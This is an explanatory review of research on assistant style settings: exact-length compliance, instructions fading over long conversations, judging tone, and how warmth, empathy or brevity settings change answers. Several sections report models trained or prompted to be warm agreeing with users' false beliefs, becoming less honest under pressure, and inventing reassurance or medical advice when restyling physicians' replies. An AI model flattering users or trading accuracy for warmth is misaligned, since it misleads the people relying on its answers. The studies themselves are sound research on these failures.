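Length should be the easiest style setting to obey, but models often miss an exact count. Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording*, published in October, asked models for answers of exactly 5, 8, 10 or 12 words. They tested 13 models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 with its reasoning switched off, and left two Gemini models out of the main results because of problems with their saved outputs. The other eleven did as follows:

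| Wording, for eight words | Exactly right |
| --- | --- |
| "Answer using exactly eight words" | 49.5% |
| "Do not use more or fewer than eight words" | 39.0% |
| "Avoid using any number of words other than eight" | 28.9% |

The requirement is the same in each row, and people judged each wording to mean an exact count at least 90% of the time. Negative wording lowered success, but so did moving the number to the end of a positive sentence, which cut it from 54.9% to 36.7% in nine of the models. Wording also affected how the models ranked. Claude Opus 4.8 came first with the plain instruction but fifth with "Use no word count except eight".

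But most of these misses are so small that they would hardly bother a user. With the plain instruction, the average error was 0.71 words. When Zhan and colleagues asked for 8 to 12 words instead of an exact number, six of the models complied 89.4% of the time.

*LARFT* (2026) uses two scores from a test called LIFEBench to measure how often responses miss a target length and by how much. One is the share of responses within an acceptable distance of the target, and the other is the average deviation as a percentage. Suppose a user asks for 100 words three times and gets 95, 110 and 160. With a tolerance of 10%, two of the three pass, and the average deviation is 25%. A developer needs both scores because a model that is always 11% too long would fail every time but annoy few people.

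Obeying several rules at once is harder. *ComplexIF* (Xu, Chen et al., 2026) tested 14 models on conversations with one to three formatting rules. The best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, obeyed every rule in 48.4% of conversations, and the average was 25.1%. Most models obeyed them all about a third as often with three rules as with one. Letting Qwen3.5 27B reason before answering raised its score from 22.3% to 37.6%. The rules, which included using certain keywords a set number of times, were harder to follow than most users' preferences.

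Models almost never follow every rule in a long list. *Prompt Design at Scale* (July 2026) reports tests of five models with 10 to 160 simultaneous rules, such as a word range, a required closing sentence, no exclamation marks and a list of forbidden words. With 80 rules, no model wrote a single perfect response. Even a model that obeyed each rule 95% of the time, independently of the others, would get all 80 right in only about 1.7% of responses (0.95⁸⁰). This is a reason not to fill all 5,000 characters of ChatGPT's custom instructions.

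### Why a style fades

The simplest cause of fading is that the instruction is no longer in the model's input. Xu and Sheng ran conversations of up to 40 turns in which the software deleted the oldest text once the input was full. A style set in the system prompt collapsed at turn 36, when the software deleted the prompt. Repeating the instruction throughout preserved the style, but the repetitions filled the available space by turn 23. Developers can avoid losing the instruction by having the software always keep it and delete other text instead.

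Models can also stop following a style instruction that is still in the conversation. *SEQUOR* (Canaverde, Alves and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models in May on 50-turn conversations, using instructions from real chats that covered style, format, language and numerical limits. When models got one instruction at the start, the share of replies that followed it fell by 26% on average between the first turn and the last. When they got three at the start, the share fell by 38%. For the best model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, the drop was up to 12% with one instruction and 25% with three.

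When the user replaced an instruction with a new one, compliance returned to its initial level, then declined again. So a long conversation doesn't stop a model from following a style instruction it has just received.

A model can stop following a formatting request even when its content stays correct. *CoReflect* (2026) describes a conversation in which the user asked for results in a standard table. The model complied at first but later went back to ordinary sentences, though the content was still correct.

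Xu and colleagues, by contrast, found no effect of conversation length between 4 and 10 turns. Their conversations were shorter, and the model under test wrote only the last reply; the earlier ones were fixed text from a strong model. In an ordinary chat, the model can also imitate its own earlier lapses. *Audio MultiChallenge* (2025), a test of spoken assistants, supports this explanation. Its earlier replies already followed the user's instructions, and compliance held steady or improved in longer conversations. A test with fixed replies can therefore miss much of the decline in compliance that users experience.

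A model that breaks an instruction may still be able to recall it. *Models Recall What They Violate* (April 2026) reports on conversations in which models developed ideas within set constraints while the user pressed them for more. Gemini Flash-Lite could still recall the constraints after every turn, but the share of its runs that broke them rose from 42% at the first turn to 79% at the second and 87% at the fifth. For GPT-5.4, the share peaked at 21%. These constraints limited content rather than style, but if style instructions behave the same way, a product can't check compliance by asking the model what its instructions are.

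When a style fades, the model tends to return to its default. *Persistent Personas?* (2025) reports that as a conversation went on, models with an assigned character scored more like the same models without one on a personality questionnaire, even though the whole conversation still fitted in the input. The default can also shift. In *The Assistant Axis* (2026), models without a system prompt stayed close to their usual character when they helped with coding or writing, but moved away from it in conversations about emotional problems or the nature of AI. A calm, neutral tone may therefore be least stable in the difficult personal conversations a user sets it for.

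Reminders during a conversation help models stay in an assigned character. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase and colleagues, September 2026) tested reminders in 1,200 conversations of 28 turns, in which GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and two open models played a student with ADHD. Repeating the full character description slowed drift out of character by 35 to 38%, and a two-sentence reminder slowed it by 22 to 27%. Sending reminders only when the software detected drift worked no better than sending them on a fixed schedule.

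A second model that wrote specific corrections slowed the drift by 87%, but this figure probably overstates how well the method works. The second model saw the scores on each item of the questionnaire that measured drift, so its corrections could target the test itself. A student with ADHD is also a much more elaborate role than "friendly" or "concise", so the percentages may not apply to style settings. A product could still easily repeat a short style instruction every few turns.

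### Measuring tone

A formula for tone can be as consistent as a word count, but it may measure the wrong thing. The formality score that Chang and colleagues used adds the percentages of nouns, adjectives, prepositions and articles, subtracts those of pronouns, verbs, adverbs and interjections, adds 100 and halves the result. "Free pizza in the kitchen" gets the maximum of 100, while "We respectfully decline" gets 0. The formula makes more sense for long passages, and Chang and colleagues don't claim it is authoritative. But a model trained on this score could learn to use more nouns instead of sounding more formal.

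Developers therefore often use a language model as the judge, but these judges make mistakes. Chang and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B compare original texts with their rewrites. It agreed with the formulas 73% of the time on formality and 84% on length. Length has a right answer, so most of the 16% disagreement there must be the judge's mistakes. Larger judges do better, but GPT-oss-120B, which Canaverde and colleagues used, still rejected 11.5% of the validation-set replies that followed the instruction.

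A judge can also be too lenient to distinguish between models. In *Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (2026), GPT-4o mini judged whether seven models followed the instruction "Use positive language", and every model scored above 99%. Assistants are usually positive anyway, so the instruction may have changed nothing. Canaverde and colleagues excluded instructions that models tend to satisfy without being told.

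They also excluded instructions on which their judges often disagreed, such as "Write a creative response". This made their results more reliable, but the most thorough test of fading is therefore probably weak evidence about the most subjective qualities, such as warmth and charm. Xu and colleagues kept instructions about tone and audience and scored them with three judges. Replacing one judge with another moved a model's score by 5 to 9 points but hardly changed the ranking of the models. A developer can therefore use a judge to compare two versions of a model, but a figure such as "90% of replies had the right tone" depends on which judge scored the replies.

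Human judgements don't settle whether a reply has the requested style either. Jalal-Kamali's six model judges agreed well on this, scoring 0.79 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Jalal-Kamali cites figures of only 0.49 to 0.54 for agreement among human annotators on judgements without a clear right answer. The models' high agreement may just mean that they learned similar standards from similar text.

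Asking raters to score a reply's warmth brings back part of the disagreement that style settings are supposed to remove. Raters no longer have to say whether they like a warm reply, but they can still disagree about how warm it is. Suppose one rater gives "Happy to help!" an 8 for warmth and another, who finds it mechanical, gives it a 4. A developer who averages their scores will treat the phrase as a 6, which matches neither rater's view.

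A user who finds level 6 on a numeric warmth setting too gushing can choose 4, provided that higher numbers always give warmer replies and each number gives the same warmth from week to week. Developers can check that the levels are in the right order by asking raters which of two replies is warmer. This avoids the problem of some raters using the scale more strictly than others.

This doesn't help when people mean different things by "warmth". One user may think of jokes and exclamation marks, and another of a sentence that acknowledges a bad day. The developer can split warmth into such habits and measure each one, which fits OpenAI's advice to describe the writing choices behind a label. Judges should agree more easily on whether a reply has these habits, but a reply can have all of them and still seem cold to the user.

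## Whether changing the style changes the substance

A user who turns up an assistant's warmth expects the same answer in a friendlier voice. Suppose someone with high blood pressure has a headache and writes, "I assume ibuprofen is fine?" A sound answer would be "Ask a pharmacist first. Ibuprofen can raise blood pressure and weaken some blood pressure tablets. Paracetamol is usually safer." A style setting could change this answer in three ways:

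- It could change only the wording. "It's worth checking with your pharmacist first" gives the same advice more gently, and the reasons can follow as before.
- It could remove content. "Ask a pharmacist first" is still correct, but a very short answer has no room for the reason or the alternative.
- It could change the content through a learned association. "You know your body best, so go ahead and get some rest!" is warm, but it is also bad advice. Warmth doesn't require agreement, but people who write warmly often agree with each other, and a model can learn the two habits together.

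The case for style settings is strongest when they change only the wording. OpenAI says its presets don't change ChatGPT's abilities, but a preset could still cause answers to leave out content or trigger other behaviour the model has learned to associate with a style. At low humour settings, for example, SteerLM responded that it didn't know any jokes.

### What happened when researchers trained models to be warm

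In the most direct test, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher of the Oxford Internet Institute trained five models to be warmer and measured how often they were then wrong. They published the results in *Nature* in April 2026 as *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, after a 2025 preprint.

The researchers sampled 1,617 conversations, containing 3,667 responses, from a public collection of ChatGPT conversations. They sampled equally from six kinds of request, including factual questions, advice and requests that ChatGPT had refused. GPT-4o then rewrote every response to be warmer. Its instructions, printed in the preprint *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), were to validate the user's feelings, write as if to a trusted friend, keep all the facts, add little length, and avoid emojis and most greetings. The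 training examples were therefore meant to differ from the originals only in style, and the researchers compared 50 of them with the originals to check.

They fine-tuned GPT-4o, Mistral Small, Qwen 2.5 32B, and the 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1 on the rewritten conversations, using supervised learning. They measured warmth with a formula that compares how likely a response is after phrases such as "My friend said" versus "The stranger said". Human raters also found the trained models warmer. Warmth levelled off after two passes through the training data, so the researchers tested the models at that point.

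The test questions had clear right answers. There were 500 each from TriviaQA (general knowledge), TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) and MedQA (medical exams), and 125 about conspiracy theories and disinformation. The models answered in their own words. GPT-4o marked the answers, and the researchers checked its marking against human marking.

The original models got between 4% and 35% of answers wrong, depending on the task. Warmth training raised the error rate by 8.6 percentage points on MedQA, 8.4 on TruthfulQA, 5.4 on the disinformation questions and 4.9 on TriviaQA. All five models got worse. On average, the error rate rose by 60% of its starting value.

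The researchers then added sentences to the same questions, such as a remark that the user was feeling down or a wrong guess at the answer ("I think the answer is London"). The table shows how many more errors the warm models made than the originals.

| What the message contained | Extra errors (percentage points) |
| --- | --- |
| The question alone | 7.4 |
| An emotion (sadness, anger or happiness) | 8.9 |
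| Sadness | 11.9 |
| Admiration or deference towards the model | 5.2 |
| High or low stakes | 7.4 |
| A false belief | 11.0 |
| A false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

The abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, which presumably describes the worse combinations of model and question.

False beliefs made the original models less accurate too, but they reduced the warm models' accuracy more. In the statistical model behind the last two rows, the gap was 6.8 points when the message contained neither a belief nor an emotion. That is more than half of the 11-point gap, so sycophancy explains only part of the warm models' lost accuracy, and the rest is ordinary error.

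The effect of sadness matters for products because people who are upset are especially likely to want a warm assistant and may find its mistakes harder to notice. In *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, McVerry (2026) describes an experiment in which people trusted a chatbot more when its style was more conversational, even when it was wrong. Changing only the wording can therefore affect what users believe.

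### Whether the warmth was to blame

Any fine-tuning can damage a model, so Ibrahim and colleagues tested whether something other than warmth explained the increase in errors. The warm models did about as well as the originals on mathematics problems and on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, except for the 8-billion-parameter Llama, which lost 8.6 points on MMLU. The warm models also refused harmful requests about as often as the originals. Their answers were shorter (734 characters against 877), but correcting for length only reduced the average increase in errors from 7.4 to 7.0 points.

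In the most important check, called cold training, the researchers rewrote the same conversations to be direct, concise and emotionally neutral, and trained the three largest models on them. The change in error rate ranged from a 3-point rise to a 13-point fall, depending on the model and the kind of question. The cold models made fewer errors than the warm ones in every condition, and the difference was statistically significant in 79% of them. The comparison is easier to interpret for Llama and Qwen than for GPT-4o, where the researchers had to use a lower learning rate for cold training than for warm training. Part of the difference for GPT-4o could therefore come from how strongly each training run changed the model.

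Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, dispute the conclusion. They took 15,870 conversations from the same source and trained three models of about 8 billion parameters on them. One copy of each model learned from the original responses and another from warm rewrites. Averaging their results over the three models gives:

| Test | Before training | Original responses | Warm rewrites |
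| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TruthfulQA | 76% | 69% | 71% |
| TriviaQA | 56% | 49% | 50% |
| MedQA | 64% | 59% | 59% |
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 68% | 55% | 60% |

Training on the conversations hurt test performance whether or not they had been made warmer. Shi and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between training on long ChatGPT conversations and testing on single factual questions.

This is a serious objection to blaming warmth for all the lost accuracy, but it doesn't explain why warm and cold training on the same conversations had such different effects in larger models. Shi and colleagues used about ten times as many conversations and only small models, which may suffer more from any fine-tuning. In the Oxford study, the 8-billion-parameter Llama was the only model to lose general knowledge, and it was not part of the cold training. Shi and colleagues also tested TruthfulQA and MedQA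 with multiple-choice questions, while the Oxford researchers found their effect in free-text answers and mostly did not find it on MMLU, which is multiple-choice. A model may still pick the right option from a list after it has started giving people soothing but wrong answers in free text.

A second experiment by Shi and colleagues suggests that training for warmth can make models less honest. They built 4,803 training examples whose subjects matched the tests. GPT-4o wrote one set of responses that were warm throughout and another whose tone depended on the subject. Models trained on the warm set stayed within 3 points of their original scores on TruthfulQA, TriviaQA and MedQA, which is the best evidence that warmth training can leave factual accuracy nearly intact. But all three models' honesty scores fell by 9 to 23 points on MASK, which tests whether a model under pressure contradicts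 the beliefs it otherwise states. The copies with a varied tone scored 7 to 29 points higher than the warm ones. The test had only 125 questions, so the smallest of these differences could be chance. In the first experiment, warm copies had scored higher on MASK than copies trained on the original responses, so the evidence on honesty is mixed.

Asking for warmth in the system prompt had similar but weaker and less consistent effects than training for it. When Ibrahim and colleagues gave three original models the instructions they had used for the rewriting, accuracy on questions where the user stated a false belief fell by up to 14 points for Qwen and 12 for the larger Llama. Shi and colleagues used a prompt based on the same instructions and found that GPT-4o mini's score on TriviaQA fell from 73% to 62%. The 8-billion-parameter Llama's score on a test of medical reasoning fell from 43%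 to 22%, but its mathematics score rose from 39% to 65%, probably because the detailed prompt led it to reason more carefully. So a company can't assume that a Friendly preset is harmless because it is only a prompt, or that results from one model apply to another.

OpenAI's internal tests of GPT-5, a much larger product, showed no increase in sycophancy after the company made the default tone warmer. However, the change in tone was small, and sycophancy was only one of the problems in the Oxford models. The published experiments used models that are now more than a year old, so they don't show how large the effect is in GPT-6 or the current Claude models.

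### What a short answer leaves out

A model asked to be brief has to leave something out, which is harmless if it drops an introduction but can mislead the user if it drops a correction.

*Phare* (Le Jeune, Malézieux et al., 2025) tested whether asking for short answers affects how well 17 leading models resist misinformation. Some of the questions came from satire and misinformation. One question was which country planned to send elite units to secure French institutions if a certain party won the elections. No country did, but explaining that takes a sentence or two, while a false answer takes one word. The system prompt was either neutral or an instruction such as "Answer the question briefly". Asking for brevity significantly reduced resistance to misinformation in 11 of the 17 models, by up to 20%.

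In December 2025, Giskard (2025), the company behind Phare, reported that newer models resisted hallucination no better than models 18 months older. The result covers hallucination in general and doesn't retest the effect of brevity, but it gives no reason to expect that the problem has gone away.

Shorter answers can also be more accurate. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (Hakim, 2026) examined 115 benchmark problems, out of 1,485, on which small models had done better than large ones. Limiting answers to 50 words for mathematics and 10 for reading comprehension raised the accuracy of four large models from 40% to 67%. Hakim's explanation is that large models make mistakes on easy problems by writing too much. But the problems were chosen because large models did badly on them, so almost any change to the prompt might have brought some improvement.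 On the reading questions that required combining information from several sentences, brevity gave the large models no advantage over the small ones. Asking for only the final answer, with no reasoning, made both groups less accurate.

Short answers are more often incomplete than wrong. *BenchOverflow* (2026) found that a reminder to be concise made some fully correct answers only partly correct, mainly because they left out supporting detail.

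Counting errors per answer can make short answers look more reliable than they are. Suppose each factual claim has a 2% chance of being wrong. An answer with 3 claims then has a 6% chance of containing an error, and an answer with 20 claims has a 33% chance, although the model is equally reliable in both. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) reports a case in which a judge checked whether answers stuck to the supplied documents. Concise answers scored higher than verbose ones, but the verbose ones scored higher after a correction for length. A test of a length setting should therefore count both the errors per claim and the necessary facts left out.

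### When a change of format or manner shortens the answer

Some style settings reduce an answer's content even though they don't mention length. *One Token Away from Collapse* (Baghaei Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 40 requests for explanations, advice and comparisons, each with and without a small restriction such as "do not use commas". GPT-4o compared each pair of answers side by side and rated the restricted answers 17 to 48% less thorough, depending on the model. Human evaluators who compared pairs from three of the models found similar losses.

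Bans on commas are a laboratory device, but the researchers also tried instructions that a company might really use:

| Instruction | Loss of coverage, Llama 3.1 8B | Loss of coverage, Qwen 2.5 7B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Use a professional tone | 13% | 20% |
| Leave out the opening pleasantry | 18% | 40% |
| Use cautious, hedged language | 26% | 27% |
| Use plain language | 33% | 50% |

Leaving out "Certainly!" or "Great question!" should be a pure change of wording. Yet it cut Qwen's average answer from 448 words to 113. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues think that instruction training teaches a model a few templates for a good answer, and that the model falls back on a brief reply when it can't begin the template in the usual way. Models without instruction training showed only small and inconsistent losses. (The figures for plain language are harder to interpret, since a simple explanation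 may properly contain less.)

In a smaller check on three models, banning bullet points, lists and dashes produced answers that kept 89% of the length of the unrestricted answers but only 58% of their factual claims. Users comparing the two by eye might not notice the missing claims. A model acting as judge also missed much of the loss when it scored each answer separately. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama, it found a drop of 3.5% this way, compared with 23% when it saw both answers together.

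Less coverage doesn't make an answer false, and some users would welcome an answer of 113 words instead of 448. But they should get that from a length setting. Most of the models tested were small, and the only commercial one, GPT-4o mini, which lost 31%, is from 2024.

Requiring a rigid format, such as the JSON that programs use to exchange data, has also affected how well models reason. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues cite a 2024 finding by Tam and colleagues that such formats reduced reasoning accuracy by 10 to 15%. They also cite Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick's *The Format Tax* (2026), which compared ten models and attributed most of the loss to the instruction in the prompt and a smaller part to software that blocks invalid output. Commercial models showed little of this loss. Stronger models may therefore cope with strict formats, although the evidence on bullet points and tone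 is less encouraging.

### Moods and personalities

A company might offer many traits besides warmth. In *Psychological Steering in LLMs*, Banayeeanzade, Tak and colleagues (2025) gave models emotions and personality traits by prompting, fine-tuning and adding a direction to the hidden state. They then evaluated the models with TrustLLM, a set of tests for truthfulness, safety, fairness and privacy.

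The main results on emotion are for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. Joy and anger each made the model less likely to correct a false statement in a question. Joy also made it more biased and easier to talk into answering harmful requests. Anger made its language more toxic but slightly improved its protection of private information, perhaps because the angry model gave shorter replies and refused more often.

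The effects of personality traits were harder to predict from the traits' names, and each reported effect is for a particular method. Adding a direction for agreeableness made a model agree more with stereotypes. Fine-tuning for neuroticism made it less resistant to harmful requests, while prompting for openness made it more aware of privacy.

Telling an assistant to feel joy had some of the worst side effects in the study, even though joy sounds harmless. Testing only the styles that sound risky would have missed these effects. Telling an assistant to feel joy is an extreme case, though, and a preset such as Quirky or Cynical may have milder effects.

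### Writing the answer before choosing the tone

If the trouble arises because the model decides on content and style together, having it write a plain answer first and restyle it afterwards might help. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues tried this with bans on commas and on the word "the". Llama's answers were 49% of their normal length when the restriction was in the original request, and 96% when the model first answered freely and then rewrote its answer under the restriction. The figures were 52% and 91% for Mistral, and 13% and 59% for Qwen. The models could evidently write longer answers in the restricted style, but planned shorter ones when the restriction was in the original request. The experiment measured only length, so it doesn't show how many facts or errors the rewritten answers contained.

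Luo, Harandizadeh and colleagues (2026), in *From Generation to Collaboration*, did count facts. They collected 163 messages from patients who had had surgery for prostate cancer, together with the physicians' replies, and had four models edit the replies to sound more empathetic. Another step extracted the medical facts from both versions and produced two scores:

recall = share of the original facts that survive in the edited reply

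precision = share of the facts in the edited reply that the original supports

The best editor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, kept 92% of the facts in the physician's reply (recall), and 91% of the facts in its version came from that reply (precision). The other three, which had 7 to 14 billion parameters, had a recall of 78 to 80% and a precision of 75 to 79%. These scores are somewhat too low because they count some changes of phrasing as changes of fact. When two researchers checked the facts flagged as lost or added in Llama's edits by hand, they confirmed 73% of the losses and 84% of the additions. After this correction, about 15% of the original facts were still missing and 18% of the facts in the edits were invented.

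Two urologists who read Llama's 163 edits found possible fabrications or clinical inaccuracies in 32 of them. The most common were recommendations for follow-up that the physician hadn't made. Others included false reassurance and unrequested advice, such as using a more cushioned bicycle seat. A model asked for empathy tends to add these things because a caring person might say them.

Asking for more empathy made this worse. The table gives the results for Gemini.

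| Requested style | Precision | Facts after editing for each original fact |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Empathic | 0.91 | 1.45 |
| Highly empathic | 0.80 | 2.24 |
| Extremely empathic | 0.78 | 2.41 |

Recall stayed about the same, so stronger empathy mostly added claims rather than removing them. For any warmth slider, results at the middle setting are therefore a poor guide to the highest one. Adding explicit rules to the editing prompt helped. Gemini then reached a recall of 0.99 and a precision of 0.93, but on only 14 messages.

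Restyling is therefore safer than answering in the chosen style from the start, but it isn't safe by itself. Given the two scores, the software could also compare the restyled answer with the plain one and show the plain one if facts have changed. This check would make replies slower and more expensive, and it wouldn't correct any mistakes in the plain answer. A company might reserve the check for medical, legal and financial questions.

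### Training for accuracy in every style

A company can instead try to train the unwanted association away. The adaptive training by Shi and colleagues used a direct tone for mathematics, logic and law, a professional one for medicine and safety, a firm one where the user might be seeking agreement, and a warm one for emotional support. All three models were more honest on MASK after this training than after training for warmth throughout. The smaller Llama also resisted the user's opinion more often, but the rate rose only from 4% to 10%. On TruthfulQA and MedQA, the adaptive copies did no better than the warm ones and sometimes did worse.

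Adaptive tone also partly overrides the user's style setting. Someone who chose a warm style and asks about a drug gets a professional answer, because the developer has decided that warmth doesn't suit such questions.

Training a model to be warm can make it less safe, but training examples that pair warmth with disagreement can prevent this. For *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, Cheung and Yang (2026) had GPT-4o rewrite conversations so that the user was sceptical and blunt while the assistant stayed warm and calmed things down. They tested four small models. Ordinary warmth training made two of them easier to trick into harmful answers, while the rewritten conversations made all four harder to trick and still left them warmer than before. Rewriting only the user's side restored much of the safety but lost the gain in warmth. Cheung and Yang didn't test factual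 accuracy, and MMLU scores fell modestly, so the method is promising but unproven for preserving accuracy.

Ibrahim and colleagues propose rewarding warmth and accuracy together, or training on responses that are warm but honest, such as those of skilled therapists. They consider it an open question whether either would work. Rewarding empathy alone doesn't seem to be enough. In a single preliminary run with a small model, Shi and colleagues found that reinforcement learning for empathy weakened factual recall and honesty.

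A joint reward for style settings would involve asking the model the same question under every setting, including versions in which the user is sad or states a false belief, and rewarding the right answer each time. Wrong answers would lose reward even if they sounded kind. None of these studies trained a model this way. Doing so would require questions whose answers a program or an expert can check, which are common in trivia but scarce in personal advice.

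### Which settings look safe to offer

A style setting is less risky if users can see what they lose by choosing it. For example, users who get a short answer know it is short and can ask for more. But if a model set to a warm tone doesn't correct a user's mistaken belief, the user has no way of knowing that it would have done so in a cooler tone.

| Setting | Main risk to substance | Whether to offer it |
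| --- | --- | --- |
| Emojis and greetings | Probably little in strong models, though a ban on opening pleasantries shortened small models' answers | Yes |
| Lists, headings and formality | Lost detail that users may not notice | Yes, after side-by-side tests |
| Length and reading level | Lost reasons, warnings and corrections | Yes, if warnings and corrections are exempt |
| Humour and playful personalities | Little direct evidence, but joy had several side effects | After tests of accuracy and safety |
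| Warmth and empathy | Agreement with errors, invented reassurance and general loss of accuracy | Only after tests with false beliefs and upset users, at every level |
| Confidence | A false impression of how certain the answer is | Not as a matter of taste |
| Readiness to agree | Endorsement of whatever the user believes | No |

Confidence is part of an answer's substance, although EVALUESTEER included it in its style profiles. "This rash is harmless" and "this rash is probably harmless" make different claims, and at most one of them matches the evidence. A company can let users choose how the assistant expresses doubt, such as with a percentage or a single word, as long as the setting can't remove the doubt.

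## Defaults, use of the settings, and limits on choice

Even a safe, well-tested style setting helps only the people who use it. OpenAI doesn't appear to have published how many ChatGPT users write custom instructions or pick a preset. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* analyzes 1.5 million conversations, but it covers what people do with the assistant, such as looking for information or practical guidance, rather than how they set it up.

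The closest public figure on preset use comes from OpenAI's investigation of the goblins, which found that the Nerdy preset accounted for 2.5% of all responses. If the six other presets had been equally popular, 17.5% of responses would have come from a preset and the rest from the default. Their popularity surely varied, and heavy users count for more in a share of responses than they would in a share of people.

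Studies of other software offer only analogies to AI assistants. In *Do users change their settings?* (2011), Spool collected the settings files of Microsoft Word users and found that fewer than 5% had changed anything. On YouTube, the controls often have little effect even when people use them. Mozilla's *Does This Button Work?* (2022) estimated that pressing "Not interested" prevented about 11% of unwanted recommendations, while "Don't recommend channel" prevented 43%. An assistant's style is more noticeable than most options in a word processor, so more people may want to change it. They can also type "shorter, please" instead of changing a setting, which a count of changed settings would miss.

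### What the default decides

In a hypothetical group of 100 users, 60 like terse answers, 40 like long ones, and a quarter of those who dislike the default change it. With a terse default, 60 users are happy from the start and 10 switch, for a total of 70. With a long default, 40 are happy from the start and 15 switch, for a total of 55. The menu helps in both cases, but the company's choice of default matters more. For users who change nothing, that choice is still a decision about average taste.

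The settings can also distort the evidence used to choose the next default. Once 10 of the 40 users who like long answers have switched, 60 of the 90 people still on the terse default like it. That is 67%, up from 60%, although nobody's taste has changed. A company that looked only at ratings from people on the default would wrongly conclude that it had become more popular, so the company also has to count the people who left.

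The majority's taste isn't always the best default either, because some mistakes are easier to put right. A user who gets too short an answer can ask for more, while a user who gets too long an answer has already spent time reading it. Suppose the first mistake costs 10 seconds and the second costs 60. If 60% of users like long answers, a terse default wastes 6 seconds per answer on average and a long default wastes 24, so the company should choose the style that most users don't prefer. (This assumes that the short answer still includes any warning the user needs, since nobody asks for a warning they don't know about.)

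### Ways of setting it

Developers usually set the default style using pooled ratings, which require only an occasional click from users. OpenAI describes its March 2026 update to GPT-5.3 Instant, which changed the default tone and cut unnecessary caveats, as a direct response to user feedback. Users can easily tell when a caveat is annoying but often can't tell whether it was necessary, so their feedback is a better guide to tone than to caveats.

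A change to the default, along with any side effects, also reaches all users at once. In June 2025, OpenAI withdrew a version of its o4-mini model less than a week after releasing it. The version was meant to improve the length of responses, but OpenAI had detected an increase in content flags.

A company can instead write rules for how the assistant should sound and train it to follow them. If it publishes these rules, people outside the company can read them and object. In early 2025, OpenAI had about 1,000 people review both model behaviour and proposed rules, and changed parts of the *Model Spec* as a result. A thousand people can't represent the tastes of hundreds of millions, but they can give reasons for their views, which users can't do with a thumbs-down. OpenAI also argued in March 2026 that a public text helps people tell whether a behaviour is a bug or a feature.

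OpenAI has since given up part of that advantage for style. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published on 29 October 2026, announced a version organised around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. The new version retires much of the detailed style guidance, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). It also adds a subsection on how the model should use conversations, memories and other context to understand what people want. A user who finds the default too chatty now has less public text to compare it with, though a more capable model may well judge tone better from context than from a rule.

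Asking each user at the start would make the choice explicit, but new users don't know what they are choosing. "How warm should I be?" means little to somebody who hasn't seen a warm answer and a cool one to the same question, so a product would do better to show both and ask which the user prefers. Many people will still skip the question and need a default. Others will want different styles for different occasions, and asking once won't reveal that.

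An assistant can also infer preferences from behaviour without asking, for example by giving shorter answers to someone who keeps requesting them. This saves the user effort, but the user may not know that a preference has been set, or that it is based on a week of unusually hurried questions. The assistant could solve much of this by asking, "You often ask me to shorten my answers. Should I keep them short from now on?" The user can then make an explicit choice with one word, based on experience.

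OpenAI's changes to thinking time, the time a reasoning model spends on a question before it answers, show what can go wrong when a company infers preferences from behaviour. On 10 January 2026, OpenAI lowered the Standard and Light levels for GPT-5.2 because it had observed that users preferred faster responses. By mistake, it also lowered Extended, the level for people who had asked for more thinking, and they got less than they had chosen for 25 days, until OpenAI restored the level on 4 February.

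The observation behind the change also has a weakness, because users notice at once that an answer is fast but may never notice that a slower one would have been right. OpenAI says it runs experiments to balance quality against speed, so it doesn't rely on users' impatience alone. A company that inferred style from users' behaviour would need similar checks, because people may also reward agreement more readily than correction.

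### What people do with a personality they can set

People who can control an assistant's personality use that control for more than choosing a tone. *Customizing Emotional Support* (2025), a study of people who built their own chatbots for emotional support, found that most participants created several personas. Some recreated a beloved pet or a close friend for comfort. One participant, under academic pressure, had the chatbot play their PhD supervisor to understand what the supervisor expected, and when lonely had it play a little daughter. Another told a simulated ex-partner about regrets they had never expressed.

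The supervisor deliberately set up a stressful conversation because it would help with a real one, so people don't always choose what is most pleasant. The study describes a small number of people in detail and can't show how common such choices are.

In *From Fixed to Flexible* (2026), 60 people configured a chatbot's personality for different tasks. Their trust in the chatbot afterwards averaged 3.85, compared with 3.57 for their general trust in automation before the study. The difference of 0.28 (95% confidence interval 0.15 to 0.40) is moderate, at about half a standard deviation. But it doesn't show that choosing the personality increased trust, because the two scores measure different things. People can trust a chatbot they have just used more than automation in general, even if they didn't configure it. Testing the effect of choosing the personality would require a second group that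 used the same chatbot with a fixed one.

Higher trust isn't necessarily good for the user either. In the trust questionnaire from *Vibe Check* (2025), a study of chatbot personality, people report whether they find the chatbot reliable and whether they feel wary of it, and wariness lowers the score. *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (2025) uses similar statements and adds others about enjoyment. Someone whom a chatbot has misled can therefore score higher on such a scale than someone who is rightly wary of its mistakes.

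A more important measure is whether people accept the chatbot's answers when they are right and reject them when they are wrong. Suppose a chatbot answers 80 of 100 questions correctly. A user who always accepts its answer gets 80 right. A user who checks the answers and corrects half of the mistakes gets 90 right, while agreeing with the chatbot less often. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) collects the data for this analysis. It assigns people to a warm or a neutral chatbot and records both whether they choose the chatbot's answer and whether that answer is correct. *Tailored to you* (2026) looks for over-reliance by giving people a test of creative thinking after they have used a chatbot that has a memory of them, survey answers about them, or neither.

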